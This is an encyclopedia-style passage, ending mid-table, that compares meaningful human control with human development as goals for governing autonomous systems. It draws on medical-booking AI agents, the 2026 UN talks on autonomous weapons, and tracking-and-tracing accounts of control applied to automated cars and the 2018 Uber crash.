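# Meaningful human control and human development as goals for governing autonomous systems

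## Two goals for governing systems that act on their own

Meaningful human control and human development are two proposed goals for governing autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars and many AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools, software or other systems. Meaningful human control means that people have enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a system's actions that their control is more than a formality. Human development, as economists and philosophers use the term, is the expansion of people's real freedom to live lives they value.

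Few people who favour human development as the goal want to abandon control, and most see control as a means to that wider aim. The dispute is largely about which goal should take priority and how to tell whether a system has met that goal.

### An agent that books appointments

Medical appointments show the difference on a small scale. In November 2026 Amazon's cloud-computing business expanded a product so that its AI agents can manage patients' phone calls by themselves, at any hour, and complete several tasks in one conversation. Kayser (2026) reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that, according to what health systems tell the company, up to 60 percent of patients' calls concern routine matters such as bookings and refills. A few weeks earlier the booking service Zocdoc had begun accepting agents that act for patients. Its chief executive called this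 a "contrarian move" in an industry that is still wary of such agents, according to Hughes (2026) in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*.

Suppose a woman with diabetes lets an agent of this kind read her clinic's messages, book her check-ups and request her prescriptions. One night it cancels an eye examination because the time clashes with an entry in her calendar, and the next free slot is four months away. Someone concerned with control will ask whether anybody could have stopped the cancellation, and whether the patient, the clinic or the company that built the agent is responsible for it. Someone concerned with development will ask whether, after a year with the agent, she is better able to look after her health. That question matters even if the agent never makes a mistake, because she may attend every appointment and no longer know what the appointments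 are for.

### Control, and the person in the loop

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons in the early 2010s. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) identifies two premises behind it. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that some human control is too superficial to count as meaningful, such as when a person presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation. The second premise also applies in a clinic, where an employee might click "approve" on four hundred bookings in an afternoon.

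Engineers often describe the person's position in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* approves each action, so if the agent proposes to cancel the eye examination, nothing changes until the patient agrees. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, like a clinic supervisor who sees the agent's bookings on a screen and has a button to halt the agent. When people are *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene, so the patient learns of the cancellation afterwards or never. A program that waits for approval at every step is not an autonomous system as defined above, but one product can mix the arrangements, for instance by booking freely and asking before it cancels.

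A person can be in the loop and still lack meaningful control, and Abbink and colleagues describe several obstacles. A system may process data in amounts and at speeds that a person cannot follow. Many systems work in ways that even their designers do not fully understand, and so many parties build, sell and run them that it is hard to see who is in control. The clinic's supervisor cannot tell from several hundred entries and the words "cancelled: conflict" whether the agent took the patient's diabetes into account.

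Human control serves two purposes. The first is to keep people in a position to prevent mistakes, which is the role of human oversight, where assigned staff watch, correct and stop a system. The second is to ensure that somebody can fairly answer for what happened. When no person can fairly bear responsibility for a harm, there is a responsibility gap. Lawmakers cannot close such a gap just by declaring that someone was in control. As Abbink and colleagues point out, the legal test of control must be independent of the result that lawmakers or courts want, so a court looking for someone to blame for the missed examination could not simply declare that the patient had been in charge. Philosophers have tried to provide such a test, with two conditions: *tracking*, that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, and *tracing*, that its actions lead back to at least one person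 who understands it and accepts responsibility.

### What people are able to do and be

The other goal, human development, draws on the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture. Sen argued against two common ways of judging how people fare, by their resources and by how satisfied they feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives his example of a bicycle, which provides transport for most people but not for a person without legs, even one who finds the bicycle delightful. Satisfaction can also mislead because people adjust their hopes to their circumstances, so someone who has been ill for years may sincerely report good health. A high customer rating would therefore be weak evidence that the appointment agent serves customers well.

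Sen looks instead at functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as holding a job or being healthy. A capability is something a person has a real opportunity to do or be, whether or not they choose it. In his best-known example, one person is fasting and another is starving. Both are undernourished, so in that respect their functioning is the same, but the person who is fasting could eat. Similarly, two of the clinic's patients might go without a screening test, one because she read about it and declined, the other because she never got through on the phone. A record of completed tests would show no difference between them.

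The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that allow someone to turn a resource into a capability. A bicycle is very useful to a person in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but of little use to a person in a desert. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use this example to argue that anyone who assesses an AI tool must examine the setting as well as the tool. The setting also matters for an agent that books medical appointments. In a 2025 survey that Kayser cites, patients in US metropolitan areas waited an average of 23.5 days for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor, and booking in seconds does not increase the number of doctors. Ratti and Graves offer their approach as a guide for auditing AI tools beyond what is legally required, so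 it would leave legal requirements of control in place.

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen also separates a person's well-being from their agency, the power to form their own goals and act on them. He treats these as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. The woman with diabetes might put off her own treatment to nurse her father. Her well-being would suffer, but she would be doing what she had decided to do. An agent that rebooked her treatment against her wishes would improve her well-being but override her agency.

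Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who did most to turn the approach into a theory of justice, sees "a huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting health capabilities, since only the second respects how people choose to live (*Creating Capabilities*, 2011). She cites Richard Arneson, who disagrees and has defended policies that push people into healthy habits. She makes an exception for children, whose compulsory schooling prepares them for later choices.

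Nussbaum argues that a government owes every citizen at least a threshold level of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form a view of the good and plan one's life
- affiliation with others
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

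The two goals remain separate even in the last item, which concerns a citizen's own power to vote, own property, seek work and exercise judgement in it, rather than a supervisor's power to halt an agent. For example, a clinic could have excellent control over its software while its patients had very little control over their care.

Sen declined to draw up a list of capabilities because he thinks the people concerned should decide through public debate which ones matter. He thinks they can often do so without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. If *w* is that weight, one unit of literacy and two of health are worth *w* + 2, while two of literacy and one of health are worth 2*w* + 1. The first combination is worth 1 − *w* more, which is positive for all four people, so they agree on the ranking even though they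 disagree about *w*. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, finds Sen's approach too vague for a theory of justice, because some freedoms are trivial, some are harmful and some limit others. Her critics reply that her list reflects the values of an American liberal. Someone assessing an AI agent could use the headings in Nussbaum's list, but under Sen's approach would have to ask the patients which capabilities matter.

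Delegation is an awkward case for both of them. If the woman with diabetes gladly leaves everything to the agent, that is her choice, and the approach is meant to protect choices. But Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, the skills and knowledge a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which also need outside conditions that allow their use. She observes that people can lose an internal capability when they have no occasion to exercise it, though she allows a surrogate to supply part of an ability for people with cognitive disabilities who could not develop it alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the philosopher John Alexander adds that a capability is incomplete if it depends on someone else's goodwill. A patient who can reach her doctor only through one company's agent depends on that company's goodwill. Whether delegation has enlarged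 her freedom seems to depend on whether she could take the task back.

### Means, limit or conflict

People seek a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. The same rule can serve either kind. For example, a clinic may require a nurse to approve every change to a prescription. If the rule becomes burdensome, what should happen depends on the reason for it.

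If control is a means to development, the nurse's approval is required because it catches errors that would harm patients. If evidence showed that it caught almost none and delayed refills for days, the requirement would no longer be justified. Abbink and colleagues partly share this view, although their subject is control. They warn against overrating control and note that more independent machines can make people safer, for example because self-driving cars avoid the risk of drunk driving. They also present the argument that people may have a duty to hand over a task when a machine would better protect the interests at stake.

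Control can instead be a limit on how anyone pursues development. An agent that improved a whole city's health would then still be unacceptable if nobody could stop it or answer for it. Nussbaum notes a similar division over human rights, which some theorists regard as constraints on the pursuit of social goals and others as part of the goal. Supporters of human development can accept constraints on how it is pursued, as Sen does. Women generally outlive men, largely for biological reasons, and a state could even out life spans by giving men better health care, but Sen rejects this because it would override claims of fairness.

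The two goals conflict when both matter for their own sake and more of one means less of the other. Consider a warehouse worker on night shifts who can deal with the clinic only at two in the morning. If a nurse must approve each change, he waits until the next day and may lose the slot. Without that approval step he gets his appointment, but nobody catches the agent's mistakes before they affect him. Better design could reduce the problem, for example by leaving bookings to the agent and prescriptions to the nurse, but it probably could not remove it. For people who value control purely as a means, the choice is a hard factual question about which arrangement serves patients better, not a conflict of principle. People who treat control as a strict limit put it first. Everyone else has to weigh the two goals, and Nussbaum's theory doesn't provide a way to trade off even her own ten capabilities,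 because she holds that a large amount of one cannot make up for the lack of another.

### Four questions for comparing cases

Weapons, cars and welfare offices have little in common as machines. Four questions make it possible to compare how people have judged them.

| Question | Meaningful human control | Human development |
|---|---|---|
| What should governance secure? | People's power to understand, influence and stop the system, with someone who answers for it | People's real freedom to live lives they value |
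| For whom? | Those who run the system or answer for it and, through them, the people it affects | Each person whose life the system affects |
| What does an evaluator inspect? | Records of interventions, staff training, stop functions, lines of responsibility | What people can do and be, before and after, and what choices they have |
| What counts as failure? | An action nobody could have stopped, or a harm nobody answers for | People with fewer real opportunities, even if the system made no error |

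The question "for whom?" already divides hospitals and patients. In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reported that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in the United States, expects patients to use their own AI agents. He thinks health systems must either block these agents or build their own. A hospital that blocks them keeps control of its schedule but takes a tool away from its patients.

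The verdict on a product can depend on what an evaluator measures. Sierra says that one of its AI agents doubled mammogram bookings, which are an output of the agent. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) names completed screenings, which are a functioning, as the next thing to measure. An evaluator interested in capability would also want to know whether the women who went without a screening could have had one, which is much harder to observe. Nussbaum concedes that in practice one mostly infers a capability from the functioning, and some critics doubt that anyone could collect the information needed about people's real choices without prying.

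Inspectors assessing human control have more paperwork to review, but it can mislead them. A manual may describe a stop button that no supervisor would press in time. Inspectors would learn more from a drill in which the agent cancels the wrong appointment and the staff have to notice the error.

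## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have argued about human control over autonomous weapons for longer than over any other autonomous system. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add protocols that each ban or restrict a type of weapon. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

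Autonomous weapons have been on the CCW's agenda since 2014. UN guidance describes them as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

### What Article 36 asked for

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group wanted people to have such control over each attack.

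Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, filled in the phrase three years later in a briefing for CCW delegates. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the two premises behind the phrase, that force without any human control is unacceptable and that pressing a button without understanding is not control. To work out what would be enough, they ask what gives people control over technology in general, and they arrive at four elements:

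- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The system works within known limits, fails without catastrophe, and lets its operator find out which goals it is pursuing.
- **Accurate information for the user.** The user understands the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- **Timely action and intervention.** A person starts the system while the information behind the decision still holds, and there is a way to step in.
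- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Identifiable people face consequences for what they did or failed to do, and so do the organisations behind the system.

Suppose a commander sends drones to search a valley for six hours and destroy any rocket launcher they detect. In the fifth hour, one of them destroys a farmer's lorry loaded with irrigation pipes. The first element concerns whether the drones could reliably tell pipes from launch tubes, and the second whether the commander knew that farmers use the valley road. The third concerns whether that knowledge was still accurate by the fifth hour and whether anyone could have recalled the drones. The fourth requires that someone be held accountable for destroying the lorry. Roff and Moyes add that the result becomes harder for a commander to predict as the area grows and the mission lengthens, so the same drone is easier to control over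 one field for ten minutes than over a valley for an afternoon.

Roff and Moyes apply the requirement of human control to the "attack", a unit in the law of war. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. From this they infer that people must judge attacks one at a time. A general's order to clear the valley would not be enough, and a weapon could not go on from one attack to the next without a new human order. But the law does not fix how long an attack may last or how far it may spread, so a government could call the entire six-hour search a single attack and cover every strike with one decision at launch. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of control to prevent this, but they concede that the limits of an "attack" are partly open, which leaves their own rule partly unsettled.

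### Four wordings

Many states took up the phrase "meaningful human control" quickly, partly because it committed them to little. Roff and Moyes say that "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to define the concept together. A state could endorse the phrase without deciding whether people must control the weapon, each attack or the wider operation.

States also want human involvement for different reasons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) lists four: safety, the attribution of responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. If safety is the reason, a well-tested drone that nobody watches might be acceptable. If responsibility is the reason, a commander must have understood what the drone would do. People who care most about dignity may insist that a human decide on each killing. Given these differences and the military interests of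 the states that build these weapons, it is not surprising that the chair of the CCW's expert group, in a United Nations transcript, described delegations as having "different understandings" of how to respond.

The US Defense Department avoids the word "control". Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. In the valley, the commander's judgment at launch might satisfy the directive even though nobody approved the individual strikes.

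The CCW expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, which Davidovic quotes, combines the two vocabularies. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. That law includes distinction (attackers must tell civilians from combatants), proportionality (civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military gain) and precautions. The draft treats control as a means to lawful conduct, whereas Roff and Moyes's first premise holds that force without human control is unacceptable in itself. One could therefore reply to the draft that a machine able to follow the law unaided would need less control. Early in 2026, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, recorded that some participants wanted the group to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One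 delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems and on any that do not allow for human control.

Another proposal is to speak of "appropriate care" for civilians. This shifts attention from the commander's relation to the machine to whether those who planned the attack did what they reasonably could to spare people near the target. The idea has some basis in existing law, because Article 57 already requires constant care for civilians. In the valley, care might mean finding out when farmers use the road or cutting the search to one hour. It might even mean leaving identification to a machine, if the machine made fewer mistakes than a tired soldier. That flexibility is the proposal's main attraction, but "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "meaningful", and the commander could take every reasonable precaution and still be unable to say why a drone struck the lorry.

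The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the original phrase. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November conference, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

### Control over a weapon's whole life

Some weapons act faster than any person can react. On the life-cycle view, if people can control them at all, much of that control has to come from earlier decisions. Davidovic gives the usual stages as design and development, testing, procurement, fielding and use, and some writers add the political decisions beforehand and a review afterwards. Roff and Moyes divide control more broadly into layers before, during and after hostilities. In the valley example, engineers decide which shapes the software will treat as a launcher, and testers find out how it handles a lorry full of pipes. A planner can exclude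 the road from the search area. Investigators later reconstruct what went wrong, and the prospect of an investigation gives everyone involved at earlier stages a reason to be careful.

The CCW's experts accepted part of this view in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they asked states in their report to comply with the law of war throughout a weapon's life cycle and to limit its targets and the duration and scope of its operations. They also said that states should train operators adequately and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with that law.

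The view is realistic about how armies work, since no operator can make up for a badly designed sensor in the last two seconds. But it can also weaken control. The engineer may have left the company years ago, the testers may have worked in a desert, and the commander may have trusted their certificate. Although each of them exercised some judgment, perhaps none of them considered the valley where the weapon is used. Roff and Moyes guard against this by treating control during the attack as the reason for the other two layers. Later discussions have been more permissive. Davidovic sees growing agreement that people can exercise the necessary judgment before deployment, which leaves room for weapons that select their own targets.

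### AI agents and the reasons for a strike

In April 2026 Davidovic argued that AI agents built on large language models could leave people formally in charge of a strike while their judgment has no real effect. The argument concerns the "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it, and mainly *data fusion*, which combines drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture.

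With older software, programmers settle in advance what counts as important and how uncertain a result must be before the system consults a person. An agent is more flexible. A commander can type that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and the agent will choose sensors, compare their data and return a probable answer. Davidovic traces this flexibility to four features:

- *Initiative*: the agent can send another drone for a second look, or accept a less certain match, without going back to the operator.
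- *Interpretation*: it weighs reports that conflict. It also interprets the rules about when to consult a person, even if a programmer wrote those rules down.
- *Goal-directed behaviour*: it breaks the commander's aim into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change.
- *Dynamic memory*: earlier observations affect how it treats new ones, so it may respond differently to two scenes that look the same to a person.

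Suppose such an agent supplies the picture of the valley. Its memory includes a launcher whose colour looked wrong in the shade of a tree, so it now accepts a weaker match. The commander sees a marked target on the screen and approves it. She has made a decision, but the strike resulted mostly from earlier steps that no person took or saw.

Davidovic proposes as a minimum standard that human judgment must be part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. This is close to the philosophers' tracing condition, except that it leads back to a reason rather than a person. Davidovic argues that the standard is not met if an agent fuses the data.

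A proponent of the life-cycle view could object that human judgment during design and testing is enough, since governments increasingly accept judgment at that stage. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step, but replies that their judgment no longer serves its purpose when it is too far removed from the agent's actions. An agent that forms its own sub-goals and changes its plans as its memory grows may act in ways that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions can explain. A successful test is a reason to trust the agent in general, but it does not explain why the agent targeted a particular lorry.

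The reply is persuasive for agents whose behaviour changes a lot in the field, but Davidovic does not say how much change is too much, and calls that one of the most important questions in the debate. The objection also still holds in a narrower case: if engineers write a no-strike zone into code that no language model interprets, their judgment still governs the agent months later. Davidovic recommends safeguards of this type.

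Davidovic doubts that a person watching the agent in real time could follow so many steps at such speed without a second AI system, which would have to do some interpreting of its own. Davidovic compares a commander who only makes the final decision to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake. Whoever selects the information therefore has a lot of power over the decision. Human analysts have always had this power, because they choose what commanders see. When an agent does the selecting, however, there is no officer to question or discipline.

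The argument is mostly about a likely future. Davidovic has no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system from the US company Anduril, runs on an agent of this kind, but plans for such agents are public. In an AI strategy published in January 2026, the US Defense Department promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later its innovation unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

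Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She advises governments to stop treating human judgment as a central safeguard where it cannot have any effect, and to work on better testing and technical limits instead. This seriously challenges control as a goal, but Davidovic does not propose human development in its place, and the aims remain safety, stability and responsibility.

### The November 2026 review conference

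In 2023, CCW members asked their expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states regarded those elements as a basis for negotiations.

The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a new law.

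The review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday, 21 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and most governments at the conference supported some version of that. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

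The conference adopted a two-year mandate. In 2027 and 2028 the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. This goes a little further than the 2023 task, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The mandate doesn't commit states to prohibit anything, and they left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to Jurist, a legal news service, they will decide that once the drafting is complete.

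Press reports differ on who prevented a mandate for a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, names only Russia. Jurist names both the United States and Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists accused both countries, but that advocacy groups mostly blame Russia. Løvold's account helps reconcile these versions. In it, both countries weakened the draft during the week, and Russia held out against the word "negotiate" at the end. However, Løvold was describing closed meetings in a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

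A public vote on 29 October gives firmer evidence. A committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", with 163 countries in favour, five against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and nine abstaining. Jurist also reports that in Geneva the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. It seems that both opposed a binding treaty and that Russia delivered the final refusal. It is harder to establish whether the United States would have blocked the text alone.

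Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters in its title, but Jurist describes the same states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The total may therefore include states that are only open to negotiations.

The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year". Pope Leo XIV and others had urged states to act before autonomous weapons become too common to regulate.

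### What human development could add

The rival wordings in Geneva refer to control, judgment, law and care, but not to human development. Human development and meaningful human control mostly overlap as goals on the question of who dies, because Nussbaum's list of capabilities begins with life. Human development may still seem a luxury in war, where the most pressing questions are who dies and who answers for it.

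The two goals differ on harms that involve no failure of control. Suppose a commander personally approves a lawful strike on a bridge, with full knowledge of the circumstances, and the drone hits exactly what she chose. Human control was excellent, but the villages beyond the bridge have lost their route to the hospital, and a woman in labour there has fewer real opportunities than the day before. Proportionality requires the commander to weigh expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to property, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers such later effects.

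Drones can also harm civilians without a strike. If farmers do not know what the drones treat as a rocket launcher, they may stop carrying pipes, and then stop using the road. An inspector would find nothing wrong in the military's logs, but could visit the valley to compare school attendance, planted fields and clinic visits before and after the patrols began, and ask people what they no longer dare to do. This evidence would give "appropriate care" more substance, because it would cover what civilians can do as well as whether they survive.

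Human development is a poor guide to the decision to kill, though. An enemy soldier also has a capability for life, and the capability approach has no rule for when a commander may take it away. The goal also becomes dangerous if governments judge it by totals. If autonomous drones killed fewer civilians than artillery, a government could present them as a gain for human development even though nobody could explain or answer for the deaths they still caused. Anyone who thinks that a person is owed a human decision before being killed will reject that trade-off and want human control to be a limit that good results cannot override. Human development would then serve as a measure of the damage that even well-controlled weapons do.

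Accountability also matters to the survivors. The farmer's family needs to know whom to ask for an explanation and where to claim compensation for the lorry. If nobody is responsible, they also lose some control over their circumstances, so a responsibility gap is itself a setback for human development.

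## What control requires of automated cars and personal AI assistants

Diplomats in Geneva could leave the word "meaningful" undefined, but engineers need a definition they can build to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with autonomous weapons but wanted an account that would also fit cars and other civilian machines.

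Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people's responsibility for an action depends on the mental process behind it. The process has to respond to reasons, so that the person would act differently in enough of the situations where there was strong reason to. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a neighbour collapse in the street, know that she ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. She isn't to blame, because her behaviour does not respond to a reason that she accepts. The process also has to be the person's own, which excludes actions that result from brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and they apply the same two requirements to the people and the machine together. They call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

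### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. For a car, let *P* be the statement that a person is on the road ahead. Then two things must hold:

- If *P* were true, the car would register a person.
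- If *P* were false, the car would not register a person.

Both statements cover a range of possible situations, so a clean record on past trips does not prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error. It did this by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

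To track the relevant people's reasons, the car must register the facts and do what those reasons require given the facts, such as slowing down for the person ahead. It must also behave differently if those reasons change. It does not have to be infallible, and how reliable it must be depends on the purpose.

The definition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a car should always obey the traffic rules set by public authorities and follow some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's private interpretation of them. A car can therefore meet the condition without responding to its driver's reasons.

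### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps to design, operate or deploy the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

The usual illustration is a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to someone else. A pilot should check before a flight that the cockpit systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he checked properly and the systems failed because their designers misunderstood them, responsibility passes to the designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must make such checks reasonably easy.

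Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may know a machine's limits but assume that its users will answer for what it does, while the users accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. No one person then both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it, which leaves a responsibility gap. The tracing condition is also meant to prevent harm, because someone who knows the machine's limits and expects to answer for the consequences has a motive to act before harm occurs.

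### Control with nobody steering

Neither condition includes steering. Engineers have traditionally understood control as a causal link between an operator and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as a departure from this view because tracking depends on how well the machine's behaviour fits the controller's reasons and goals.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) retells a thought experiment by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that illustrates the difference. Lucy is on her way home in an automated car and asks to drive. The car hands over control, but a few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes control back and avoids a collision. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish *proximal* reasons, which are close to the action, such as Lucy's wish to drive now,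 from *distal* reasons, which are broader and more remote, such as safety. Under their rule, the car follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. When the car takes over, Lucy loses operational control, yet the car responds to her reasons better than her own driving did.

### The Uber crash of 2018

In 2018 an automated car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a human test driver on board.

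The reason the car should track is hardly in doubt, since a person on the road is a reason to brake or swerve for anyone involved. But the collision alone doesn't prove that the car failed to track it, because even an excellent car could hit someone who stepped out too late for braking to help. An investigator would have to test the car with the same pedestrian on and off a marked crossing, by day and by night, walking and pushing a bicycle. If the car stopped only at marked crossings, it would be tracking crossings rather than people, much as the classifier tracked snow. The failure is plainer in a 2016 crash that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention, in which a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for part of the sky and the car's driver was killed.

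Kozlovski argues that the tracing condition requires more than naming the safety driver, or a software engineer, as the responsible person. That person needs the training and the physical and mental capacity for the role, and the car must make it technically feasible to intervene. Suppose the test driver accepted responsibility but had come to believe, after weeks of uneventful trips, that the car would stop for anyone, while the engineers knew it might not but relied on the driver to notice. Nobody would then have met the condition, even though the driver was in the loop in the everyday sense (strictly speaking, on the loop).

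Arrangements that depend on one operator commonly have this weakness. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that operators often have incomplete information and little time, and tend to accept what the machine proposes. The driver's presence does not settle whether tracing failed in the Uber case, because that depends on what each person knew and could do.

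A car with no driver could still be under meaningful human control. One example would be a shuttle that runs on a fenced lane, where it never meets pedestrians or cyclists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that designers can improve control by changing the road as well as the car. The shuttle's operations manager knows that its sensors fail in heavy snow and that she will answer for any decision to run it, and she has the authority to suspend the service. If she does so on snowy mornings, the shuttle responds to the relevant reasons within its lane and its conduct traces back to her, although nobody steers it or watches each trip.

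That verdict says nothing about whether the shuttle is worth having. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are explicit that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The city might have closed a bus route to pay for the shuttle and left one district with no way to get to work. Both conditions would still hold, and only someone concerned with human development would have grounds to object. (Santoni de Sio later wrote a book on human freedom in the age of AI.)

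### What moves people and what ought to move them

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp objects that "reasons" has two meanings. A *motivating* reason is the consideration that a person acts on. A *normative* reason is one that counts in favour of the action, whether or not it moves anybody. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports this, because a drug addict who acts on a craving has a motivating reason but still lacks the control that responsibility requires.

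The choice between motivating and normative reasons affects which cars count as tracking their passengers' reasons. In one of Kozlovski's examples, a passenger who wants revenge tells his car to drive over a neighbour's flower bed. If motivating reasons count, a car that obeys is tracking his reasons and a car that refuses is not. If normative reasons count, only the car that refuses is tracking them, which seems right. But Kozlovski also imagines a gambling addict who tells the car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons to stay away, yet it seems wrong for a car to overrule its passenger's choice of destination. Sen's distinction between well-being and agency partly explains why. A refusal might protect the man's family, but it would also let a car manufacturer decide where he may go.

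The two meanings also give different results in one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own cases. A commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, because an unlawful attack will bring a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon tracks her reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and that she is clearly culpable. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails the tracking condition, though she is still the obvious person to blame. His reading is therefore more useful for deciding what engineers should build than for deciding afterwards who was responsible.

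### Four properties that an evaluator can check

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties for engineers. In one of its scenarios, a car can normally complete a whole trip by itself, but its driver must supervise it constantly. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises the car's autonomy. The driver does not have to hold the wheel, and the car does not monitor whether the driver is alert. When it needs help, it shows a message and sounds a loud alarm.

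The table sets out the properties and how an evaluator might check each one in this car.

| Property | What to check |
|---|---|
| **A bounded domain of use.** Designers state where the system may operate and what it ought to do there, and it stays within those limits. | Written limits, both technical and moral; test drives at the edge of them, for example in roadworks or fog |
| **Compatible representations.** People and machine have suitable and matching pictures of the situation and of each other. | What drivers believe the car can do, compared with test results; what the car registers about the driver |
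| **Responsibility matched to power.** Nobody carries more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system. | The time between alarm and collision, compared with the time that real drivers need to take over |
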